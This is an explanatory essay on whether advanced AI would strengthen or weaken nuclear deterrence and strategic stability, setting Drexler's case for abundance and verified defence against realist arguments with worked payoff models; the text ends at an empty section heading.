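# How advanced AI could affect deterrence and strategic stability between states

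## Deterrence, strategic stability and the security dilemma

States with nuclear weapons have so far avoided all-out war with one another, partly because each has threatened to retaliate against an attack. This is a form of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect retaliation or failure. The prospect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the old question of whether security could rest more on cooperation and shared prosperity than on threats. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is the most prominent of the writers who think it could. They think AI might multiply wealth, make the outcome of rivalry too uncertain for states to count on winning, and allow defences that rivals can verify. Deterrence theorists and realists doubt that any of this would remove states' reasons to fear each other.

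In this debate, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including research and weapons design. The term overlaps with two more common ones, "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the first as AI with human-level cognitive abilities and the second as AI that surpasses those abilities.

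It is hard to say how close existing systems come to that, partly because the standard keeps changing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recounts that people once thought a machine able to win at chess, and later at Go, would be intelligent, but called these machines programs once they had won. He wrote that by spring 2026 machine-learning algorithms, which find patterns in data where older systems followed hand-written rules, were widely used for internet search and for predicting trends. Evidence on how armed forces would build them into nuclear systems was still "nascent" at best. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a study of Russian ideas about deterrence published that January, likewise makes no empirical claim about AI in Russia's nuclear decisions. Most claims about AI and nuclear war are therefore inferred from older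 theory.

States may also not know when a rival has built superintelligence. After the first Soviet atomic test, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, but some officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. There will probably be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

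### Threats, warnings and promises

A state can deter an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial). Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares denial to protecting a car with a camera or an anti-theft device, which sends the thief to an easier target. Nuclear weapons shifted the emphasis towards punishment, because a handful of them could wreck a country even if its army was undefeated. The strategist Bernard Brodie concluded in 1946, in a passage that the Modern War Institute essay quotes, that the military had existed chiefly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

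Punishment deters only if the other side believes it will come, which strategists call credibility. But retaliation usually hurts the state that carries it out, and the economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He treated most conflicts as bargaining, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. He used the word "threat" only for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning only has to convey a truth, while a threat needs a commitment, meaning some arrangement that leaves the threatener little choice but to follow through.

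By that test, nuclear retaliation is a threat in the strict sense, because a government whose cities have already been destroyed gains nothing obvious by destroying the attacker's. American planners tried to commit the United States to retaliating by stationing troops in Europe as a "trip wire", so that an invasion would kill Americans at once, and by staking national honour on a response.

A threat also requires a believable promise not to harm those who comply, as Schelling's hold-up puzzle shows. A man with six bullets holds twenty people for ransom. They can overwhelm him if they accept six deaths, but if he convincingly announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, nobody wants to be first. Even if they find a way to threaten him together, he has no reason to surrender unless he believes their promise not to kill him afterwards. Nuclear deterrence likewise works only with an implied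 promise not to destroy a rival that behaves. A state with too great a capacity for surprise attack may be unable to make that promise believable, and its rival may then strike first for fear of being disarmed. A state that is merely growing stronger has similar difficulty making its promises believable, which theorists call the commitment problem.

### Forces that can strike second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that two nuclear powers do not automatically deter each other, contrary to what most Western commentators assumed at the time. Its central distinction was between forces able to strike first and forces able to strike second, and it held that only the second kind deters. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

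Wohlstetter disputed a journalist's claim that even ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, he replied, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. Besides surviving, a retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. The public record showed that American bombers flew about four per cent of the time, some without bombs or full tanks, although it was popularly believed that a third were in the air at any moment.

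One of Wohlstetter's arguments bears directly on the hope that AI will make rivalry too uncertain to be worth pursuing. Some commentators of his day were reassured by how little anyone knew about missile accuracy and numbers. Wohlstetter answered that they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. Uncertainty deters only if the potential attacker feels it, and an attacker is less uncertain because it knows its own weapons better, studies the defender's weak points and chooses when to strike.

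Attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems are called counterforce. Schelling's 1959 essay "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", which he shortened for *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why they are the main source of danger. In a Western gunfight either man can kill the other, but only the one who shoots first survives, so each has a reason to draw. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by hurrying. Schelling concluded that protecting the weapons mattered more than protecting the people. He also concluded that a weapon able to hurt only cities is defensive in effect, since its owner has no reason to strike first, whereas the owner of a missile accurate enough to hit other missiles is tempted to use it early. An error of two or three miles hardly matters against a large city, but it may mean that an attacker needs several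 shots to destroy a missile under reinforced concrete.

His arithmetic on arms limits follows from the same idea. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a probability $p$ of destroying its target. If the attacker fires $k$ missiles at each of the defender's $N$, the expected number of survivors is

$$S = N(1-p)^k.$$

If each shot has a probability $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ of destroying its target, an attacker needs about 200 missiles to reduce a defender's 200 to 100. Reducing 400 to 100 takes two shots at each missile, or 800 in all, and reducing 800 to 100 takes three at each, or 2,400. Equal limits are therefore safer when they are high, which is the reverse of what most people expect from disarmament. This calculation assumes one warhead per missile. If a single missile can attack several targets, the attacker needs fewer missiles and the conclusion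 weakens.

Mutual assured destruction exists when each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other's society. American policy moved towards it partly because of cost. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes a study he led as an Air Force general of missile defences, fallout shelters and other ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, for less money. This finding depends on the relative cost of attack and defence, so cheap enough defences would overturn it. Wohlstetter had earlier argued that if both sides had leakproof defences, neither could deter the other, but that this would hardly matter because nuclear war would do relatively little harm. In 1958 he thought such defences were becoming steadily harder to achieve.

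### What counts as stability

Strategic stability, in its narrower sense, is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but Horowitz says it should happen only if a state deliberately chooses it because a core interest is at stake, and never because a state felt pressed to strike first. He uses a wider sense himself, in which two or more countries see the whole balance of power between them, including intentions as well as weapons, as stable. Zatsepina, following the nuclear analyst James Acton, instead adds to the narrower sense the condition that states have no incentive to race for more nuclear arms.

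Whether a situation counts as stable can depend on the definition used. Two states that keep building well-hidden submarines have a stable relationship under the narrow definition but an unstable one under Acton's. A new technology could also leave nuclear forces safe while upsetting the wider balance of power, so a writer who calls a technology "destabilising" might mean either that it threatens nuclear forces or that it upsets that balance.

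Governments also understand deterrence differently. According to Zatsepina, "strategic deterrence" in Russian doctrine since 2010 has meant a continuous effort to shape an adversary's behaviour in peace and war, using military and non-military means together. An action that Russian officers regard as deterrence may look to Western officers like the start of an escalation.

### The security dilemma

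A state that arms for its own safety can make its neighbours less safe, and their response may leave it worse off than before. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state is an aggressor. In 1958, for example, the United States was preparing to place Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, and supporters of the plan expected them to strengthen deterrence. Wohlstetter observed that missiles so close to the enemy would be potent in a surprise first strike, even if they could not survive an attack and retaliate, and that the enemy might have difficulty telling what they were for. He thought such a force would tend to provoke war. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and other states can tell it apart from offence.

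Fear can compound in the same way. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of each other's fear could lead two rational players to war by turning small initial probabilities of attack into large ones. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks, but it also raises the chance that its owner will answer a false alarm with a real strike. Because each side chooses alone and ignores the danger that its false alarms create for the other, both make their systems too sensitive. If the two are equally likely to attack deliberately and must adopt identical systems, their best bargain is to have no warning systems at all, unless going without would itself make a surprise attack tempting.

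Schelling compared rival states to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Both would be safer if each were slower to shoot, but neither can inspect the other's readiness to fire, because it depends on what the other man would decide in an emergency as well as on his equipment. An agreement about warning systems is hard to verify for the same reason, since inspectors can count radars but cannot see how long a government would wait to be sure of an attack. Software that weighs ambiguous signals would pose the same problem. Zatsepina argues that the race for AI may also deepen the security dilemma, as each power fears falling behind.

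Realists trace all this to the absence of any authority above states. No police force will rescue a government that trusted the wrong neighbour, so each must protect itself and consider what rivals could do as well as what they promise. Many realists infer that governments care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential realists, was nonetheless optimistic about nuclear weapons. He thought they made leaders cautious because anyone could calculate what one country could do to another, and he wrote that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

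Liberals in international relations theory mostly accept that there is no world government, but they assume that states can still benefit from restraint. Trade gives each state an interest in its partners' prosperity. Treaties, inspections and the expectation of future dealings let governments check and reward one another's conduct, so a state may keep an agreement because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

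### Enemies with a common interest

Deterrence involves a good deal of cooperation. Schelling held that interests are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. Short of that, both sides would rather avoid some outcomes, just as an employer and a union both want to avoid a strike that ruins the firm. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) listed what the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to gain: a smaller advantage for whoever struck first, fewer false alarms, less risk that a third country would drag them into war, and some savings on weapons that cancelled each other out. None of this required trust, and he thought that pretending to trust might even get in the way. Ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass, and two nuclear forces aimed at cities amounted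 to a larger exchange of hostages.

His example was a pause in nuclear testing. When he wrote, both powers appeared to have stopped without a treaty or inspections, apparently because each expected the other to resume if it did. This restraint was real, but it ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

The history of attempts to control nuclear weapons suggests that states may have to fear each other before they cooperate. Hatz summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues on two such attempts. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic technology under an international body, failed because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Two cases cannot establish a rule,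 but they fit Schelling's view better than Drexler's. Drexler's claim is more ambitious because Schelling wanted cooperation to make mutual threats safer, while the cooperation Drexler describes would have to hold as those threats lost their importance.

Even modest arms control becomes outdated quickly. Schelling cautioned that a satellite both sides welcome because it warns of an attack may help the attacker find targets a year later, and that by the time negotiators agree on which missiles to ban, new analysis may have removed the reason for banning them. If advanced AI speeds up weapons research, negotiators will have even less time to reach an agreement before it is outdated.

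## The argument that abundance weakens the motive for conquest

When two states divide a fixed amount of land, oil or money, one can gain only what the other loses, so a state that wants more has a motive to take it. In a London talk titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked how that motive would change if AI were about to multiply the total a thousandfold. He developed this argument for cooperation in a 2024 essay of the same title and made it part of a wider strategy in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* in January 2026. "Paretotopia" is his name for the range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously. It comes from the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

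He expects growth on this scale to come from AI that automates research and development, including work on better AI, and then production. He uses the factor of a thousand as an illustration and gives no date for it. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate it takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so no government has ever had a thousandfold gain to consider when deciding whether to go to war.

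Drexler's argument works only if the gain falls within the period that leaders plan for and they believe in it beforehand. In 2018 he thought leaders were far from believing this, because the technologies he considered realistic did not seem credible to policymakers. He proposed that analysts draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that governments would have plans ready when they changed their minds in response to events.

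### The odds a conqueror would need

Extra wealth usually matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Drexler represents this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. In his example, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He shows the consequences for conflict in diagrams, without calculating any odds. The figures below illustrate his reasoning but are not his.

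Suppose two states hold 0.5 units of resources each, and let the utility of holding $Q$ be

$$u(Q) = \ln\left(\frac{Q}{0.5}\right),$$

so that today's holdings are worth zero. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal share is worth $\ln(1000) = 6.91$ and a 90 per cent share is worth $\ln(1800) = 7.50$. If the total grows by only half, the same shares are worth $\ln(1.5) = 0.41$ and $\ln(2.7) = 0.99$. Now suppose that one state tries to seize 90 per cent, and that failure would return it to what it holds today. The attempt pays only if its chance of success is above

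$$p^{*} = \frac{u(\text{equal share})}{u(\text{90 per cent share})}.$$

After 50 per cent growth the threshold is 41 per cent, which an ambitious government might think it could reach. After thousandfold growth the threshold is 92 per cent.

Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that no state could justifiably be confident of winning a race for advanced AI. It cannot know how quickly algorithms will improve, what its rivals have developed in secret, how reliable its own intelligence is, or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. But Wohlstetter's point about missiles, that an attacker is usually less uncertain than the defender, also applies to AI.

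The threshold also depends on what happens to a state whose attempt fails.

| What the state has left if it fails | Threshold after 50% growth | Threshold after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's holdings | 41% | 92% |
| A tenth of today's holdings | 82% | 94% |
| A tenth of the enlarged total | 73% | 73% |

If a failed attempt would leave the state with a tenth of what it has now, as a nuclear war might, the threshold is 82 per cent with modest growth, and abundance raises it only to 94 per cent. In that case, fear of retaliation deters the state more than abundance does. If the loser still gets a tenth of the enlarged total, the threshold is 73 per cent however large the growth. Abundance therefore discourages conquest only if conflict would destroy or prevent the growth. That is plausible for a war that wrecks factories and data centres, but much less so for a quick seizure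 of power after which production continues.

Drexler acknowledges two other limits in notes to the 2024 essay. One is that leaders must face, in effect, a single decision about a large jump in wealth. Wealth could also increase about a thousandfold through seventeen successive rounds of 50 per cent growth. If a failed grab in any round forfeited only that round's growth, a state would face the 41 per cent threshold seventeen times but never the 92 per cent threshold. Growth usually arrives in small steps, so this condition may be hard to meet even if AI eventually produces everything Drexler hopes for.

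The other limit concerns logarithmic utility itself. Moving from half the total to 90 per cent of it always adds 0.59, however large the total is. With more growth, that 0.59 becomes a smaller share of what a successful grab yields, falling from 59 per cent after 50 per cent growth to 8 per cent after thousandfold growth. Drexler recognises that the formula does not quite capture his point, which is about how the choice looks from today. He suggests that a person who lives on $100,000 a year would be much keener to double that income than to turn a coming $100 million into $200 million. This seems right about people and their own spending, but less obviously right about a government choosing how much power its country should have.

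Abundance may also weaken a rival's motive to resist. After 50 per cent growth, a state left with a tenth of the total has lost 70 per cent of what it started with and has a strong reason to fight. After thousandfold growth, the same share would make it 200 times richer than today. Drexler stresses that everyone would be far ahead even then, but he also relies on opposition from other states to make greed risky. If resistance meant either winning an equal share or falling back to today's holdings, it would be worthwhile only with at least a 77 per cent chance of success. A rival that cared only about its own wealth might well give in, and an aggressor that expected this would have little to fear. People do often reject lopsided offers even when they lose by doing so, but that means they are comparing shares, and realists say that states do too.

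### What realists say states are comparing

Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), as quoted in an Open University course, that even large gains for both parties will not lead them to cooperate as long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. Waltz (2000) later mocked liberals for wanting to get "the relative out of relative gains".

Mearsheimer (1994) gives a fuller derivation in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He starts from the absence of any authority above states and adds four assumptions: all states have some ability to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, all want above all to survive, and all think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but he argues that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power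 as they can get. Long friendship does not remove the fear entirely. Britain and France had been close allies of West Germany for almost forty-five years, yet both began to worry about German power as soon as reunification was in prospect.

Mearsheimer's comparison of two kinds of state applies directly to Drexler's argument. A state interested in absolute gains needs to know only that total wealth is growing and that it will get some of the increase, while a state interested in relative gains must also ask how much the others will get. Liberals might confine this second question to military affairs, but Mearsheimer applies it to trade as well, because military strength depends heavily on economic strength. If two rivals' economies each grew a thousandfold, both could support far larger armed forces.

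If a state values its power relative to a rival's, abundance does not change its motive for conquest. Holding 90 units against the rival's 10 makes it nine times as strong, and so does holding 90,000 against 10,000. Two equal states would still have the same incentive to compete for a nine-to-one advantage.

Growth also makes it harder to say what a fair division would be. If the two unequal states split the new wealth equally, the stronger ends up with 50,040 and the weaker with 49,960, which erases nearly all of the stronger state's relative advantage. If they keep their old proportions, the weaker stays just as far behind in relative terms. In his talk, Drexler imagined the second arrangement, with today's billionaires still the richest and building starships while the poorest have only orbital spacecraft. He also said that a state should aim for an outcome its rivals would see as reasonably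 fair, but a leading power and a rising one may disagree about which arrangement is fair.

Joseph Grieco tried to put the realist position into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He described states as "defensive positionalists", which want mainly to stop others from improving their relative position. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examined his formula in detail. In its usual notation it is

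$$U = V - k(W - V),$$

where $V$ is a state's own gain, $W$ is its partner's, and $k$ measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Grieco held that $k$ is always above zero, even between allies. Suppose an agreement would bring one state 100 and its partner 150. The first state's utility is $100 - 50k$, so it refuses if $k$ is greater than 2. Multiplying both gains by a thousand leaves that limit at 2, because the gap grows as fast as the gain.

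Lieshout showed that Grieco's formula is less pessimistic than the theory behind it. Grieco wrote that a state will decline an agreement if it expects its partner to gain more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and $k$ is 0.7, the state's utility is 0.5. This is positive, so the state should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if the parties fail to agree. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance and still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. This supports Drexler's argument to some extent, since an uncontrolled race for advanced AI might be bad enough to make an unequal agreement attractive.

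Realists disagree about how much power states want. Mearsheimer thinks they try to maximise their relative power, in which case no division of AI's benefits would satisfy them for long. He acknowledges that others, including Grieco and Waltz, think states mainly want to keep the position they have. A leading state of that kind could accept growth that preserved its lead. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, attacks the premise that survival comes before everything else and blames it on Mearsheimer's neglect of economics. Governments accept slightly weaker defences to pay for schools and pensions, which suggests that their concern for relative power has limits. They might still refuse a large military disadvantage, however much wealth they were offered in return.

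### When the comparison matters

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a game-theoretic model to trace states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. He argued that liberals and realists were wrong to dispute what states want, because assuming different preferences could not explain why the same state cooperates in some circumstances and not in others. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares Powell's reasoning to how economists explain the behaviour of firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and they attribute the difference in behaviour to the market.

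The main constraint is whether a state can use its gains to attack. In Mearsheimer's account of the model, relative gains matter little when the technology of war makes the losses from aggression so great that force is no longer at issue. Mearsheimer considers this argument essentially realist, and it does put security first.

Miller makes a related point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In his version, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat, so over three rounds each loses 3 by cooperating together or 15 by cheating together. Liberals often use repeated games like this to show why states might restrain themselves now for the sake of later benefits, and the growth Drexler promises is a very large one. But this reasoning requires both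 players to survive the first round, and Miller observes that if one can eliminate the other, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, also found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more. For example, suppose state A can make a deal that brings it 100 and brings B 150, while C gets nothing. A falls 50 behind B but moves 100 ahead of C, and if A refuses, B may make the deal with C and leave A behind both. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states dominate. If the United States and China were far ahead of everyone else in advanced AI, they would be close to the two-state case, where his reply to the realists is weakest.

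In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He found Powell's model more constructive but thought it left out other reasons states might care about a gap in gains.

Later work by Powell suggests how growth itself could make war more likely. Powell (1996) tied the probability of war to the disparity between the distribution of power and the existing division of benefits. When the two roughly match, a state would gain too little by fighting to justify the costs of war. If two states agreed to share AI's wealth equally, but one of them turned AI into much greater military power, that state could expect to win more by force than the agreement gives it. As Drexler argues, the extra wealth would also give both states more to lose in a war, so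 the danger would depend on how large the disparity was relative to the damage a war would cause.

### American policy towards Japan

The United States' dealings with Japan in the late 1980s are a useful test of Powell's reasoning, because the two countries were rich allies that did not expect to fight each other. Porges describes an arrangement, begun under the American occupation, in which Japan would be the Switzerland of the Pacific and the United States would be its protector and main export market. On Powell's reasoning, Washington should not have minded much if Japan gained more than the United States did from a particular deal.

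The United States did mind Japan's gains. Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), which Mearsheimer cites, examined American policy on the FSX fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Mastanduno found that concern about relative gains was an important influence in all three cases, whereas fear of cheating was not. The two countries were to develop the FSX together, and Americans worried that Japan wanted to build its own military aircraft instead of buying theirs. In electronics, the Economic Policy Institute (1989) reported that the Pentagon and its research agency were trying, in the name of national defence, to halt the decline of American manufacturing in fields such as semiconductors and high-definition television, an initiative it called unprecedented. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, argued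 that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine America's ability to exercise power.

The disputes still ended in bargains. In the satellite case, described by Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999), the United States could have imposed sanctions under "Super 301", a provision of its 1988 trade act aimed at unfair trade. Instead, the two governments agreed in June 1990 on how Japan would develop and buy satellites. The terms did not legally bind Japan, but it largely kept to them, and the United States imposed no sanctions.

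This evidence counts against any claim that wealthy states stop comparing themselves with others. It is weaker evidence for the realist explanation of why they compare. Powell doubted that threats to survival could explain concern about relative gains in trade talks between the United States and the European Community, and Mearsheimer agreed. Mearsheimer mentions two other explanations. One is strategic trade theory, which holds that a government can enrich its country by helping its own firms outdo foreign ones. The other is people's ordinary habit of measuring their progress against others'. Neither gives a state a reason to invade. Mastanduno also studied only three cases, all in advanced industries, so they cannot show how often Washington ignored relative gains. The comparison seems to have harsher effects where war is conceivable, as American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips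 to China suggest.

### Motives that wealth does not buy off

In a note to the 2024 essay, Drexler traces war back to tribal fights over land, but adds that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes in their own right. He writes that even if competition for resources vanished, its effects "would persist indefinitely."

Territorial disputes can be about more than resources. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. That may be true of the fish and the gas, but the governments involved also disagree about who is sovereign there and whose navy may control the water. Argentina and Britain fought in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and little economic value to either country at the time.

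Miller gives the example of the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Miller describes any goodwill that followed as a dividend of the agreement, and he argues that it did not change how the land was divided. Growth from AI would be a much larger dividend, perhaps large enough to persuade a government to accept a border it dislikes. But two states still could not both have the same land, and a government that had promised its people all of it might be no freer to compromise after becoming richer.

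Status is scarce in a similar way, since two states cannot both be the leading power. Drexler answers that rivals could keep their ranking while everyone's standard of living rose. That might satisfy the leading state but not one that wants to replace it. He concedes that a desire for power over others "remains problematic".

Rulers may also turn down wealth that threatens their ideology or their hold on power. In 1947 the United States offered Marshall Plan aid to eastern as well as western Europe. Stalin refused it and made Czechoslovakia withdraw its acceptance, because he feared that American money would loosen Soviet control. A government today might prefer a smaller economy that it controls to a share in a much larger one that depends on foreign AI systems or inspectors. Such a ruler would bear the losses from cooperation personally and immediately, while most of the gains would go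 to other people. Some theorists add that a long rivalry can become part of a state's identity, so that its leaders find continued conflict less unsettling than the uncertainty of peace.

Abundance could still make wars slightly less likely by removing the material reasons that often accompany these motives, but it cannot make a state safe. The 2024 essay asserts that states with very unequal resources could be secure from one another, but leaves the explanation to other work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Drexler writes there that a rival's vast resources are not a threat until the rival uses them against you. Even a government with no desire for conquest must be able to stop a neighbour from attacking, which Drexler says would require defences that work and some way to check that others are not preparing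 to strike.

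## The argument that verified defence could replace threats

Drexler believes advanced AI could supply both. He uses the term "defensive stability" for a balance in which verified defences make attack futile for every side, and he expects governments to move towards it once they see how risky the alternative is.

Drexler thinks the risk comes mainly from uncertainty. His essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds to the unknowns listed in his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. A government may not even know how much its own side knows, because secrecy keeps policy analysts from judging classified claims. It may also be wrong about what is secure. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023, had spent years undetected inside critical American infrastructure. He thinks this kind of uncertainty is so persistent that states can rely on it to push them towards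 cooperation.

Drexler also accepts that uncertainty about who would win a war could end. AI might make one side so much stronger that both could predict the winner, and a state that expected to lose might then turn to nuclear weapons. One of his examples is a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. Uncertainty may also make states race harder while it lasts, since a government that cannot see a rival's secret programme has reason to assume the worst. Drexler grants that under this uncertainty, seeking enough strength to deter a rival looks the same in practice as seeking superiority.

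### Defence on a different scale

Drexler thinks advanced AI would let states design, manufacture and deploy complex systems far faster than they can now. Under his argument, defensive weapons could cost more than the weapons they stop. If rivals agreed to limit offensive weapons and then built a hundred interceptors for every remaining missile, the cost of each interceptor would hardly matter. Kent found that the Soviet Union could have overwhelmed American defences for less than those defences cost. Drexler's scheme avoids this problem only by limiting the attacking force, so it depends on each side being able to check how many weapons the other has.

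Drexler's general principle is that "advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." For example, if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic after its release, AI could watch gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. Most of the difficulty lies in positioning the resources properly, which here means having machines monitor every laboratory able to make DNA. Drexler acknowledges that such power to intervene suggests dystopian possibilities.

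He also predicts the order in which the necessary capabilities will arrive. Provably secure software comes first, then ways to verify selected facts without revealing others, then enormous productive capacity, then the rapid deployment of new systems. Overwhelming, verified defences come last because they depend on all the rest. If he is right, states will be able to mass-produce new offensive weapons before they can defend against them.

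### The late pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that governments continue their present policies while analysts and participants in unofficial talks between rivals prepare detailed plans for verified defence. He thinks it would be unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now. When the dangers of the race become hard to ignore, they would switch to those plans, "late in the game, but before a crisis". He calls this a late pivot and thinks the change in military forces might take years, or in some scenarios only months. Defence contractors and military laboratories would still have work, building defensive systems, so the institutions best placed to block the change would have a reason to accept it.

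The same continuity makes the pivot easy to reverse, because a factory that can switch from attack drones to interceptors can switch back. Waiting also gives one side more time to pull ahead. Drexler himself warns that a state confident of winning might provoke an attack from a rival that feared subjugation, and neither side would have an obvious signal that the time left to pivot was running out.

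The move towards defence could also stall halfway. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter attacks and any war they fight is large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and shorter. If this is right, an incomplete move towards defence could leave both states worse off than before.

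### Why a shared interest is not enough

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler has two states each choose between cooperating, which means seeking defensive stability, and trying to dominate. State A's payoff comes first in each pair below.

| | B cooperates | B tries to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A tries to dominate** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler put the question marks there because nobody can tell who would win. If each side has an even chance of gaining or losing 100, mutual competition is worth 0 on average.

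Drexler's payoffs do not support his claim that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. If a state is certain its rival will cooperate, it gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by trying to dominate. If it expects its rival to try to dominate, it loses 100 by cooperating and averages 0 by trying to dominate too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because trying to dominate is better for each state whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

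The result depends on a gap of five points. If a government valued domination at only 90, perhaps because ruling a hostile population is expensive, the game would become the stag hunt that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes. All the hunters prefer to catch a stag together, but any who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead, so mutual confidence is enough for them to cooperate. Drexler notes that he based the small gap on material welfare and may have undervalued the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land, either of which would widen the gap.

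Inspection can change the incentives. The following calculation extends Drexler's matrix and is not his. Suppose two states have agreed to cooperate, and each has a probability $d$ of detecting a secret bid for dominance by the other. Detection returns both to mutual competition, worth 0. If a state thinks its rival will make such a bid with probability $r$, it expects

$$95(1-r) - 100r(1-d)$$

from cooperating and

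$$100(1-r)(1-d)$$

from making a bid of its own, which succeeds only if the rival cooperates and fails to notice. Cooperation pays when

$$d > 0.05 + 0.95r.$$

If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, inspection has to catch only 14.5 per cent of bids, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it has to catch 52.5 per cent. States that already trust each other could therefore manage with quite poor inspection, while those that suspect each other, and need an agreement most, would have to inspect much more thoroughly.

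Risk aversion lowers the required detection rates less than one might expect, because trusting a rival is also risky. Even a government that valued a guaranteed 95 as highly as 100 would need detection rates above 10 and 50 per cent. More importantly, the calculation omits the possibility that a race might end in a war that both sides lose. If that risk reduced the value of mutual competition to −50, the thresholds would fall to about 7 per cent and 27.5 per cent.

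Late detection has the opposite effect. Suppose a cheating state is caught only after it has gained half the advantage it wanted, so that it ends with 50 and its victim with −50. The thresholds then double. At a 10 per cent chance of cheating, inspection has to catch 29 per cent of bids, and at 50 per cent even perfect detection is not enough. Since advanced AI might let a state turn a short lead into a large one, speed of detection could matter more than thoroughness.

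The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms and that governments act on what they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Better sensors would do little to deter a rival that expected no serious response to a detected violation.

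### Pressing a rival to cooperate

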